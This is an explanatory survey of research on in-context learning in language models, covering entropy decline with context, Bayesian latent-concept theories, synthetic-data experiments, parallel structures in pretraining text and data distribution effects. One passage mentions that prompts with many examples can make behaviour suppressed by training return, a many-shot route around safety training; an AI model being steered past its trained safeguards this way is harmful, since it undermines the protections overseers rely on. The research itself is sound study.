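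In English, prediction loss keeps falling over long stretches of context. In the mid-twentieth century, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and concluded that context stopped helping much after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the exercise with four language models instead of people. On web pages, the loss was still falling at around 10,000 characters, though on poetry it did seem to level off. As the context grew, the models also became almost certain about an increasing share of tokens.

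These studies measured c_t, the loss of particular models, but the derivation concerns h_t, the entropy of the text itself. Nobody can find h_t by counting, because almost every long context occurs only once. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, got around this by training models on larger and larger amounts of the same text. Each model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, and for short contexts the bounds converged. They describe the result with the formula

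$$h_n-h_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}$$

and estimate γ at 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and at 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. On this formula, doubling the context removes about 20 per cent of the remaining excess in the stories and 17 per cent in the articles, compared with 50 per cent for the coins. On TinyStories, different architectures gave consistent results, including one that isn't a transformer, so the decline does seem to be a property of the text.

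Cagnetta and colleagues also explain why models learn to use long contexts late. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and in a small corpus the link between distant tokens is too weak to distinguish from chance. They estimate that ten times as much training text lets a model use a context about three and a half times as long. Kaplan's group and Scheibner and colleagues both saw models learn short-range patterns before long-range ones. But Cagnetta and colleagues measured only a few tens of tokens, so extending their results to a modern context window is a big extrapolation.

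A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model is making full use of a long prompt. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) proves that a predictor that sees only the last ℓ tokens can come within I/ℓ of the best possible average loss, where I is the amount of information the past carries about the future. For the bag with two coins, I is 1 bit, so a predictor that remembers only ten flips can come within 0.1 bits per flip of the best loss. The bound is less useful for text, where I would be infinite if the power law continued indefinitely.

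It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from working out what kind of document one is reading. In *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, De Giuli (2026) attributes the slow decline to lingering uncertainty about the grammar a given document follows, much like the bag-of-coins picture. Riechers and colleagues point out that nested structure, such as brackets within brackets, can produce a power law even when all the text comes from a single source. They expect natural language to involve both effects. Scheibner and colleagues note that if a hidden variable explained the whole decline, text would have to be extremely predictable once the variable was known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character.

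### How much of the gap remains

The derivation removes the objective gap, because adapting to context is part of predicting well. If the entropy falls with context, a model must adapt to reach the minimum loss. Premise 2 of the mismatch argument is therefore false for the broad sense of in-context learning on text like the training text.

Few-shot prompting is a harder case, partly because it involves the narrow sense. After a few lines of the prompt that pairs English phrases with French ones, a model could start to predict French text after each arrow. Its loss would then fall from line to line, since most tokens aren't French, even if it never translated a phrase correctly. That would be in-context learning in the broad sense but not the narrow one. If the training text contained many such lists, a model that minimized the loss would also have to translate, because translating lowers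 the loss further. So the argument extends to the narrow sense, but only for prompts that resemble reasonably common documents.

Riechers and colleagues state that their proof covers text from the training distribution and that a full account of other prompts is beyond its scope. The two coins show why this limit matters. Suppose an ideal predictor trained on the coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, is given flips of a fair coin. With no context, it predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is correct, and its expected loss is 1 bit. After one flip it leans heavily towards one of its two coins, and the expected loss rises to 1.38 bits. In the long run it is nearly always confident that it is seeing one of those coins, and the loss approaches 1.74 bits. It would have done better to ignore the context, even though its predictions are the ones that minimise the training loss.

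Feder and Urbanke observed a lasting penalty of this kind in a trained transformer. Each of its 64 training symbols stood for a pair under a fixed code, and the two halves of each pair followed separate patterns. They then shuffled the symbols without retraining the model. They calculated that an ideal predictor that kept using the old code would end up with an extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol, which no amount of context would remove. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits. Feder and Urbanke expect language models to have a similar extra loss on out-of-distribution text however long the prompt is, though the networks they tested had at most 26 million weights.

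In both of these examples, the training distribution at least determines what the model will predict. Any sequence of heads and tails can come from either coin. But a prompt that could never occur in training brings back the problem of predictors A and B. Riechers and colleagues accept this, and can say only that no network's expected loss on such prompts will fall below the entropy of the new source.

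The problem may be smaller for large language models than for the two-coin predictor, because the web contains far more than two kinds of document. A predictor trained on coins of every bias handles a fair coin well. Similarly, *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on artificial documents about a few random topics failed on new topics, while one trained on thousands of topics coped with them. Lampinen and colleagues point out that even a network trained only to store a list of numbers and reproduce it later can do so with numbers it has never seen.

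In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) argue that new prompts usually overlap with old ones. A model that has never seen "You are now speaking to a teenager" can still use what it learned from many similar openings. The paper also proves that, in an idealised setting, some in-context learner makes the best possible predictions in a new environment, meaning new conditions for collecting data, such as a different city. This holds if the new environment is closer to one of the training environments than to any training environment with its two labels swapped. The proof shows that such a learner exists, but not that next-token training on ordinary text will find it. The condition about swapped labels also makes the theorem harder to apply to Rong's sorting task, which labelled sports as animals. The comparison isn't exact, because the learner in the theorem sees earlier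 inputs without their labels and Rong's prompt included them.

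## The view that the prompt picks out a task known from pretraining

Few-shot prompts may work by showing a model which of its existing abilities to use. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that examples mostly help GPT-3 locate a task it already learned in pretraining. They tested French-to-English translation on a version they took to have 13 billion weights. With ten examples in the format of the GPT-3 paper, it scored 27.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. With only the labels "French:" and "English:" and no examples, it scored 33.3. Adding ten examples in this simpler format made almost no difference (33.4), but adding one lowered the score to 27.6, because the model tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story.

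On a smaller version of the model, the simple labels did slightly worse than the ten original examples, though another prompt without examples did slightly better. These results cover only one task, but they support nostalgebraist's view that GPT-3 already knew French. They do not explain why a model trained to predict the next token can locate tasks at all.

### A hidden concept behind each document

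Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an answer in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They imagine a simplified world in which a hidden variable, called a latent concept, governs the whole text of each document. One such concept might be "short biography", where documents tend to give a person's name, then a nationality, then an occupation.

In this world, a program writes each document in two steps. First it draws a concept θ from a prior p(θ), which sets how common each concept is. Then it generates the text with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each one. In a biography, the states might stand for "name", "nationality" and "occupation". The concept determines the probability of each move, so two concepts can use the same words in different orders.

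As with the coins in a bag, next-token training rewards a model for working out the hidden concept. The same ability could then help with a prompt like this:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

GPT-3 gives "Polish" as the most likely continuation. On Xie's theory, an ideal model gets there by averaging over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\theta}p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$$

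The last factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. If the examples put nearly all the probability on the biography concept, the model's prediction is almost the same as that concept's prediction. Ortega and colleagues had used the same kind of average for their hidden sources. The new difficulty is the distribution gap. The prompt follows "German" with Mahatma Gandhi, where a biography would give an occupation, and this is improbable even under the right concept.

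### When the examples outweigh the joins

A made-up example shows how this can still work. Suppose that before the model reads the prompt, the odds on the right task are 1 to 1,000. Each example is 20 times as probable under the right task as under its rivals, so it multiplies the odds by 20. Each unnatural join between examples is only a quarter as probable under the right task as under its rivals, so it divides the odds by 4. Together, an example and its join multiply the odds by 5.

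| Examples | Odds on the right task | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 to 1.6 | 38% |
| 5 | 3.1 to 1 | 76% |
| 6 | 15.6 to 1 | 94% |

Each example adds the same amount of evidence, but the probability stays low for the first three examples and then rises steeply. If each join divided the odds by 25 instead of 4, the odds would fall with every example.

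A lower prior delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. At prior odds of 1 to a million, nine examples would make the task more likely than not. This may matter for attempts to train unwanted behaviour out of a model. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) cites work by Arora and others in which Bayesian formulas predicted how suppressed behaviour returns when a prompt contains many examples.

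Xie and colleagues state the requirement as an inequality. If θ* is the right concept and each example has k tokens, then for every rival θ

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\varepsilon_{\text{start}}+\varepsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the signal, a sum of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences that measures, token by token, how much evidence an average example provides against the rival. The noise, on the right side, is an upper bound on how much the rival could gain from the abrupt start of each example and from the separator between examples, such as a line break. In the numerical case, the signal is ln 20, or about 3.0, and the noise is ln 4, or about 1.4.

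When the inequality holds, the weight of every rival shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues prove that the model's answer then approaches the most probable answer for the task. Longer examples help because each extra token can add signal, while the noise per join stays the same. The inputs are evidence too, which might explain why random labels often do little harm. Some rivals are too similar to the right concept for the inequality to hold, but they also make similar predictions, and under further assumptions the error they can cause shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

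How much an example helps to identify the task depends on which other tasks are plausible. Tong and colleagues note that pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris fits both "capital" and "largest city", while pairing Australia with Sydney rules out "capital". They also gave a large Qwen3 model eight examples that paired countries with sports. Its accuracy on new countries was 20 per cent when several rules could explain the pairs and 60 per cent when each sport was distinctive of its country.

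The theorem has demanding assumptions. The model must match the pretraining distribution exactly, and θ* must be one of the concepts in that distribution. Any hidden state must be able to follow any other under θ*, so that no prompt has probability zero. Separators mustn't strongly favour one concept over another. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* reports Ferenc Huszár's complaint that the assumptions about how the task relates to the training distribution are very strong, and that the task is more like sequence completion than classification.

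The same article reports Gabriel Poesia's objection that a model can make as few errors as a Bayesian predictor, which makes the fewest possible, without being one. Cross-entropy loss largely solves this problem for text like the training text, since only the true probabilities minimise it. But prompts are rare in the training distribution, so the loss hardly distinguishes between predictors that treat them differently. The assumption that the model matches the training distribution exactly hides this problem, so we need experiments to tell whether real training produces models that behave as the theory requires.

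### A small world with known concepts

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called GINC. Its 1,000 documents contain about ten million meaningless tokens, generated from five concepts. The researchers trained small transformers and recurrent networks on this dataset, then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples, each three to ten tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number of examples and their length.

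They then removed the latent structure. When all the documents came from a single concept, a transformer gained nothing from examples. When the transitions between tokens were random, it also failed to learn in context, even though it had seen every possible transition. In this setting, exposure to varied sequences wasn't enough, and the model needed the mixture of concepts. These results don't show that web pages are organised in the same way.

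Models trained on GINC also reproduced some of GPT-3's odd behavior. In a version of the dataset with more concepts and more predictable transitions, the first few examples lowered accuracy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unusual structure interferes with the model's predictions until the prompt contains enough evidence, and they compare this with GPT-3's results on LAMBADA. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

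Model size may have an effect that the theory doesn't cover. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, transformers with 12 and 16 layers had the same validation loss, 1.33, but scored 81 and 85 per cent on prompts. The margins of error overlap, and with a vocabulary of 150 the advantage disappeared, so this is only weak evidence that size helps beyond lowering the loss.

For real language models, nobody has a list of the concepts in the training data, so the evidence is less direct. On the Stanford AI Lab blog, Xie and Min cite a study by Razeghi and others of GPT-J, a language model with public training data. GPT-J did better at few-shot arithmetic when the numbers in the question were common in that data. Xie and Min take this as a sign that the model uses the prompt to locate what it learned in pretraining. But the model may simply have seen more arithmetic with common numbers, which would help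 it regardless of how it used the examples in the prompt.

### Do trained models predict as Bayes' rule requires?

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on prompts made from mixtures of function families. In one experiment, each output was a weighted sum of ten inputs. The first weight was 3 in one family and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine varied at random from prompt to prompt. An ideal predictor combines the best guess for each family:

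$$\hat{y}=\beta_1\,\hat{y}_1+\beta_2\,\hat{y}_2$$

Here β₁ and β₂ are the posterior probabilities of the two families, which change as more examples appear in the prompt. The transformer's errors and the weights the researchers recovered from its answers both almost exactly matched this predictor's at every prompt length. The researchers point out that the formula has no separate stage for recognising the task before solving it.

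The training data also determined what the models guessed when they had little evidence. For wave-like functions, a transformer trained equally on all frequencies showed no preference among them. A transformer trained mostly on low frequencies favoured them until the examples ruled them out, and training weighted towards high frequencies had the opposite effect.

These models were explicitly trained on demonstrations. Feder and Urbanke came a little closer to ordinary pretraining by using next-token prediction on artificial sources. Besides the coin and symbol tests described earlier, they trained four-layer models on a mixture of three source families. After four tokens of a new sequence, the models' loss was within about 0.005 bits of an ideal predictor's, which also had to infer the family.

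Feder and Urbanke also used the ideal predictor to forecast how a trained network would respond to changes that were absent from its training. In one test, they gave a network trained on symbols that stood for pairs a sequence in which both underlying patterns changed after 256 tokens. The theory implied that the two changes would add 0.345 bits per token to the loss at a late position in the sequence, twice as much as one change would, and the measured increase was 0.350. The agreement is impressive, but they knew the family of sources and the prior exactly, and nobody knows these for a language model.

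In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested large language models on coin flips. They found that the models often start with a skewed estimate of the coin's bias but then broadly update as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the deviations from Bayes' rule came from the poor starting estimate. Flips in the prompt also had more influence than an explicit statement of the coin's bias.

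Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They tested the martingale condition, which applies to data whose order carries no information. If a Bayesian predictor extends such data with samples from its own predictions, its forecast must stay the same on average, because invented data contain no new information. For example, after seven heads in ten flips, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. Inventing a head would raise the forecast to 9/13, and inventing a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average is

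$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{9}{13}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{13}=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to fill in the rest. If the model violates the condition, its forecast for a patient can depend on which patient it fills in first.

Falck and colleagues gave several language models 50 coin flips and let them generate more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor over the next 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated when the data were short statements about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

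They also checked whether uncertainty fell at the Bayesian rate as the models saw more flips. It fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that when a model's answers satisfy the martingale condition, its forecasts settle to a limit as it generates more, and the spread of possible limits measures the model's uncertainty.

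The failures on long sequences are the least informative, because small errors build up. A model that makes an error on 1 per cent of flips has a 22 per cent chance of at least one error in 25 flips and 63 per cent in 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by concentrating on short sequences and designing their checks to tolerate outliers. They suspect that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin flips because of instruction tuning. If so, those results are poor evidence about pretraining.

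A perfect predictor of web text could fail the test. A column of zeros and ones on a web page needn't be independent coin flips, and a good predictor would allow for other possibilities, such as a pattern that changes halfway down. Xie's ideal model doesn't treat the examples in a prompt as independent either, since under the pretraining distribution each one depends on what came before. So the violations are strong evidence against the idea that language models treat examples as an unordered sample, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they infer a latent concept from text.

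Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models violate the exact conditions and ask how much this worsens their predictions. An ideal predictor of unordered examples would ignore the order in which they appear, but language models are sensitive to it. The training loss penalises this sensitivity only to the extent that it worsens predictions, and the effect can be small. They prove that averaging a model's predictions over all the orders never raises the expected loss, and any reduction measures how much sensitivity to order worsens the model's predictions.

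After 256 symbols from a random binary source, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was 0.020 and 0.011 bits higher than that of Bayesian predictions. With four possible symbols, the differences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. The researchers mixed in a small uniform probability to avoid extreme penalties. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to simple frequency counts, especially when the models had seen few symbols.

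These gaps are small, but by the 1/(2n) rule, an ideal predictor that started out ignorant of the coin's bias would lose only about 0.003 extra bits per flip after 256 flips. The models' extra loss on binary sequences is roughly four to seven times that. "Approximately Bayesian" therefore seems a fair description of their predictions on simple sequences, but they use the evidence less efficiently than an ideal predictor would.

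### Tasks outside the pretraining mixture

The theory has trouble explaining how a model learns tasks absent from pretraining, since Bayes' rule never selects a task with zero prior probability. When Xie and colleagues drew GINC prompts from five new concepts, the transformer failed to learn them in context. But GPT-3 did learn to label sports as animals in Rong's test, so the theory must account for unfamiliar tasks.

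Xie and colleagues suggest that concepts may have parts that a model can recombine. Suppose pretraining covers ten topics and ten formats but only 40 of the 100 possible pairs. A model that represents topic and format separately could infer each from the prompt and so handle a pair that was absent from pretraining.

This is a sensible reply, but it changes the theory. A predictor that matched the training distribution exactly would give the other 60 pairs zero probability. To handle them, a model must go beyond that distribution. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how, so the explanation then depends partly on inductive bias.

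Small-scale experiments suggest that transformers have a bias that helps here. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) found in *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* that transformers can generalise to new combinations even where the Bayesian posterior is undefined. The transformers were also less prone than a Bayesian predictor to settle on a single source. That could help with unfamiliar prompts, since the two-coin predictor did badly on a fair coin because it settled on the wrong coin. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain everything these models do.

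Panwar and colleagues found a similar departure. They built functions from sets of ten terms chosen from 55. Transformers trained on only a few sets failed on new ones. Those trained on thousands did as well on new sets as on familiar ones, though their accuracy on the familiar ones fell somewhat. An ideal predictor for the training mixture would have used only the sets in that mixture.

Tong and colleagues try to extend the Bayesian theory, treating unfamiliar instructions and unfamiliar tasks separately. They find that examples can outweigh a single misleading instruction, which works like the odds calculation. If the instruction divides the odds by 25, two more examples that each multiply the odds by a net factor of 5 make up for it. But if every example has its own misleading instruction that divides the odds by more than 5, the prompt will never identify the task.

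They tested the contrast by giving the large Qwen3 model three-digit additions with the wrong operator. When every example used a multiplication sign for addition, the model's probabilities for the correct digits steadied as examples accumulated. When the wrong sign varied between examples, the probabilities kept fluctuating, even with dozens of examples.

The proof needs three main assumptions. First, the examples must distinguish the right task from every rival. Second, the odds implied by an instruction must change smoothly, and stay finite, along a path from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. This path runs through the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. Third, the real model must stay close to the idealised predictor that this smooth extension defines. As noted earlier, the pretraining distribution can't determine whether the last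 two hold.

For an unfamiliar task, Tong and colleagues suppose that a plan breaks it into K familiar steps. With N demonstrations, they bound the error by adding up the errors of the steps:

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\right]$$

The number α_k measures how quickly the demonstrations identify step k, and β_k measures how hard that step is to identify. The term ε_k is the difference between the real model and the ideal one. More demonstrations shrink the first term but do not by themselves reduce ε_k, so one unreliable step can spoil the result.

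An experiment on seven-digit addition compared two plans on a small Llama model. The first used operations the model had practised, such as six-digit addition, and the model's probabilities for the correct steps were fairly steady. The second required seven-digit additions as intermediate steps, which the model couldn't do reliably, and this plan did worse than asking for the answer directly.

This result assumes that someone supplies the plan, that the demonstrations show every intermediate state, and that the model handles each step in a separate call. These conditions may hold for an AI agent working through a list of instructions, but Rong's prompt gave only words and their final labels. If GPT-3 solved that task by combining familiar steps, it had to find the steps itself.

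## The view that ordinary text contains patterns that work like examples

The distribution gap may be smaller than it looks. Few web pages consist of paired inputs and outputs, but writers often reuse a template with different words, and a reader who has seen the template once can better predict how the next version will end. If this happens often enough, ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at learning from examples.

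Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, call a pair of phrases like this a parallel structure. One illustration is a passage about infant deaths among refugees in Gaza, in which a sentence about estimating "mortality rates again in 2015" comes just before one that begins "Infant mortality in 2013". The first sentence gives a model some reason to expect a year after "in" in the second. The passage also contains looser pairs, such as "We will estimate" and "it can be", which share only a grammatical pattern.

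### How to find parallel structures

Chen and colleagues treat a phrase as a final token x and the tokens c that come before it. Two phrases in the same context window form a parallel structure if they come from the same distribution. Nobody can check this directly with one sample of each, so the researchers used an indirect test. If two phrases are examples of the same task, training a model on one should help it predict the other. They took the smallest GPT-2 model, with weights w, and gave it one step of training on the earlier phrase, which changed the weights to w′. The strength of the pair is the resulting change in the log-probability of the later phrase's final token, x₂, given the tokens before it, c₂:

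$$\alpha=\log p_{w'}(x_2\mid c_2)-\log p_w(x_2\mid c_2)$$

For instance, if the training step raised the probability of "2013" from 0.02 to 0.03, the strength would be ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The context c₂ is at most 12 tokens long, so it usually doesn't include the earlier phrase. Any improvement in the prediction has to come from the changed weights.

To save computing time, the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at once, so their method finds a stretch of text that helps with a later token but doesn't identify the phrase responsible. In a sample of 10,000 windows, the shortcut's scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the exact ones.

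The strongest pairs included repeated phrases, synonyms, matching line breaks, and basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average. A long few-shot prompt also requires a model to use text from several hundred tokens back.

### What happened when the patterns were broken

Chen and colleagues then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion weights, on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. In one version of the text, they replaced the final token of the later phrase in each of the strongest pairs with a random token. In a control version, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

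The models were tested on nine simple tasks, such as changing a verb's tense or copying the last word of the input, with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt. The table gives the average accuracy of the three larger models, in percentage points above chance.

| Model size (weights) | Clean text | Random tokens replaced | Parallel structures broken | Other long-range links broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
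| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 28.1 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 37.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 37.6 |

Across all four models, breaking parallel structures cut accuracy by an average of 51 per cent relative to clean text, while random replacement cut it by about 2 per cent. The two largest models lost 37 and 38 per cent, and the smallest must have lost about three quarters. The effect holds at every size, but it may well be weaker in larger models.

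The models still had the knowledge they needed for the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the largest model scored 62.4 per cent if it had trained on text with broken parallel structures and 62.1 per cent if it had trained on text with random replacements. Breaking the parallel structures had mostly damaged the models' ability to pick up a task from a prompt.

The last column of the table covers tokens that are easier to predict with distant context but don't belong to parallel structures. Replacing these tokens cut accuracy by 17.5 per cent on average, but by only about 3 per cent in the two largest models. So parallel structures seem to do more than train a model to use distant context.

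Plain repetition doesn't explain the effect either. When Chen and colleagues kept the pairs that ended in the same two tokens and broke only the other parallel structures, accuracy still fell by 38 per cent. Accuracy on a copying task fell by 82 per cent, even though the text still contained all its repeated phrases. The researchers conclude that models generalise between different kinds of parallel structure.

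### Objections to the experiment

The copying result has another possible explanation. Replacing tokens removes a pattern from the text, but it also makes earlier text misleading at the points where it would normally help, so a model can lower its loss by relying less on that text. If the model learned to rely less on context in general, it would also get worse at copying.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that replacing tokens is more aggressive than skipping them during training. They chose replacement because GPT-2 could already learn in context and would probably have kept that ability if they had only skipped the tokens. The experiment therefore shows only that a model can lose much of its few-shot ability when templates stop being reliable. Showing that the model got the ability from templates in the first place would require training new models from scratch, which the researchers lacked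 the resources to do.

A second objection is that the explanation is nearly circular. The detector selects phrases from which a model can learn about other phrases, and in-context learning uses what a model can learn from some phrases about others, so some connection between the two is to be expected.

This objection has some merit, but the result is still informative. The detector measures what a model learns when its weights change, whereas the tests measure what it learns from a prompt with its weights fixed, and the two measurements could have disagreed. The comparison with other long-range links also matters, because the researchers selected those links by how much distant context helped GPT-2's predictions. If any useful distant context were enough to produce in-context learning, breaking those links should have damaged it by a similar amount.

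The experiment also doesn't measure how common parallel structures are, because the researchers set the cut-off themselves and tried replacing between 5 and 20 per cent of the candidates.

### Later experiments that trained models from scratch

Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, removed a much more obvious kind of example, documents that contain two languages. They trained models with 1.35 billion weights on English web text mixed with French, German or Spanish, where about 2 per cent of the documents were of this kind. Without these documents, the models' average BLEU score for translation with five examples in the prompt fell from 22.3 to 9.8.

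The researchers then put back only the documents that contained translations, such as a flat advertised in French and then in English. These made up about 0.3 per cent of the corpus, but they brought the score back to 20.2. Documents that mixed languages without containing translations brought it only to 12.4. So a tiny fraction of the training text can account for most of a model's few-shot performance on a task.

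The removed documents probably taught the models more about translation than about using examples. Models trained without them still produced German sentences with roughly the right meaning, but they dropped details such as "immediately" or turned "kids" into "family". Scores on other tasks across languages, also given five examples in the prompt, fell by 10 per cent or less. If the documents had taught a general ability to learn from prompts, removing them should have lowered those scores more.

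In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) added patterns to the training text instead of removing them. They trained models with up to a billion weights on ordinary text interspersed with snippets in which a sequence of 20 random tokens appeared twice in a row. The snippets strengthened the attention heads that copy earlier text, but hardly affected scores on standard few-shot tests. The best billion-weight model trained with snippets scored 24.3 per cent, and the one trained without them scored 24.2. On 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the billion-weight model trained only on ordinary text did clearly better.

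This fits the finding that parallel structures matter even when they aren't repetitions. But every model of a given size had the same computing budget, so the snippets replaced some natural text, which may explain part of the difference.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small models from the openly documented Pythia family and blocked weight updates from the text that most promoted copying heads. This is a gentler kind of removal than the parallel-structure experiment used. The blocked text was at most 10 per cent of the training data in the period they studied, and much of it was highly repetitive XML, LaTeX, code and meaningless strings. Blocking it delayed the copying heads and weakened in-context learning in the broad sense, and duplicating it had the opposite effects.

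However, the copying heads eventually reached similar strength in all the models, and they kept developing even when the researchers temporarily blocked 95 per cent of the text. Unlike translation, this kind of copying doesn't seem to depend on any small set of documents. These models had at most 160 million weights, and the experiment didn't test whether they could learn a task from demonstrations.

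### Rare words that come in clusters

Parallel structures are hard to vary one at a time in real text, so other researchers have studied simpler statistical properties. One is burstiness, the tendency of a word to appear in clusters. "Tadpole" is a rare word, but a page that uses it once will often use it again. A model gets few chances to memorise facts about a rare word, so the surrounding page may be the best source of information about it.

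*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes a test of this idea with images. Each training sequence contained eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. A character usually kept the same label throughout training, so a model could succeed by memorising the labels. In bursty sequences, it could also find the label earlier in the sequence, because the ninth character had already appeared three times among the eight. A second character also appeared three times, so that choosing the most common label wouldn't work.

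The researchers tested the two strategies separately. To test in-context learning, they showed the model two new characters, four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random. To test memory, they asked for the label of a familiar character that wasn't among the eight examples.

Making more of the training sequences bursty improved in-context learning and worsened memory. So did increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer. In-context learning also improved when a character's label could change between sequences but stayed the same within each one, much as "bank" tends to keep one meaning within a document. More varied drawings of each character helped too, which surprised the researchers.

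All of these changes made memorising harder or less useful, and so made the earlier context more useful to the model. But rarity alone was not enough, because in-context learning required both bursty sequences and a large number of characters.

Language models can both remember facts and learn from a prompt, while these models at first did only one or the other. The researchers got both by making some characters much more common than others. They used Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the item with rank r is

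$$p(r)\propto\frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

All items are equally common when α is 0, but when α is 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the first, and the third most common appears one-third as often. The researchers expanded their collection to 12,800 characters by rotating and flipping the images. The ten most common characters make up about 29 per cent of the data when α is 1, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when α is 0. With α at 1, the model memorised the common characters and still learned new ones in context.

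Word frequencies in many languages also follow Zipf's law with α close to 1. This is suggestive, but the researchers warn that the best value of α may depend on the details of training.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to language models is that the networks were explicitly trained on demonstrations. Every training sequence was a list of inputs and outputs, and the loss scored only the last label, although a model could have done well by ignoring the earlier examples. The data also can't be the whole explanation, since recurrent networks trained on the same sequences never learned in context.

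### The cost of rare tasks

Azizian and Hasan (2026) argue in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that even if rare items encourage in-context learning, having more of them involves a trade-off. They assume that each training sequence comes from a hidden task θ, drawn from a distribution π. If π is heavy-tailed, unusual tasks are rare but not vanishingly so.

For an ideal predictor that has seen T observations from a task θ*, they prove a bound on the error in identifying it. The part that depends most on the training distribution is proportional to

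$$\frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)}$$

A task that was rarer in training may need more observations, as in the odds calculation for Xie's theory. The table assumes that a single number describes each task. It compares the logarithm in this formula for a bell curve and for a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance (Student's t with three degrees of freedom).

| Distance of the task from the average (standard deviations) | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed distribution |
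|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 13.4 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

For the task ten standard deviations out, the bell curve would need about five times as many observations to shrink this term to the same size.

The drawback of a heavy-tailed distribution is that a small sample of tasks represents it less well. Real models see only a limited number of training tasks, so they may do badly on tasks they haven't seen. Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression problems and found that, with unlimited training tasks, heavy-tailed distributions gave better results on very unusual tasks and worse results on slightly unusual ones. With few training tasks, the advantage disappeared.

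They also found that more training tasks are needed when each observation depends strongly on earlier ones. Cutting the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error in sequences with a long memory but made almost no difference in sequences with a shorter one. Words in a document depend heavily on earlier words, so if the result also holds for text, a language model may need a very wide range of tasks in its training data.

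All of these experiments used numerical data. Azizian and Hasan suggest that their theory explains why skewed frequencies helped only up to a point in the image experiments. Their theory only loosely matches those results, because in-context learning was already strong when every character was equally common. Skewed frequencies mainly let the model memorise as well as learn in context.

### Recombining familiar operations

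Repeated templates could teach a model to continue the patterns found in ordinary text, but people also write prompts for tasks that no document contains. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) develop in detail the suggestion that models handle such tasks by combining familiar operations. One document might name the capital of a country, and another might list American states and describe each in the same way. Someone who knows both operations can understand a list of countries and capitals without having seen one.

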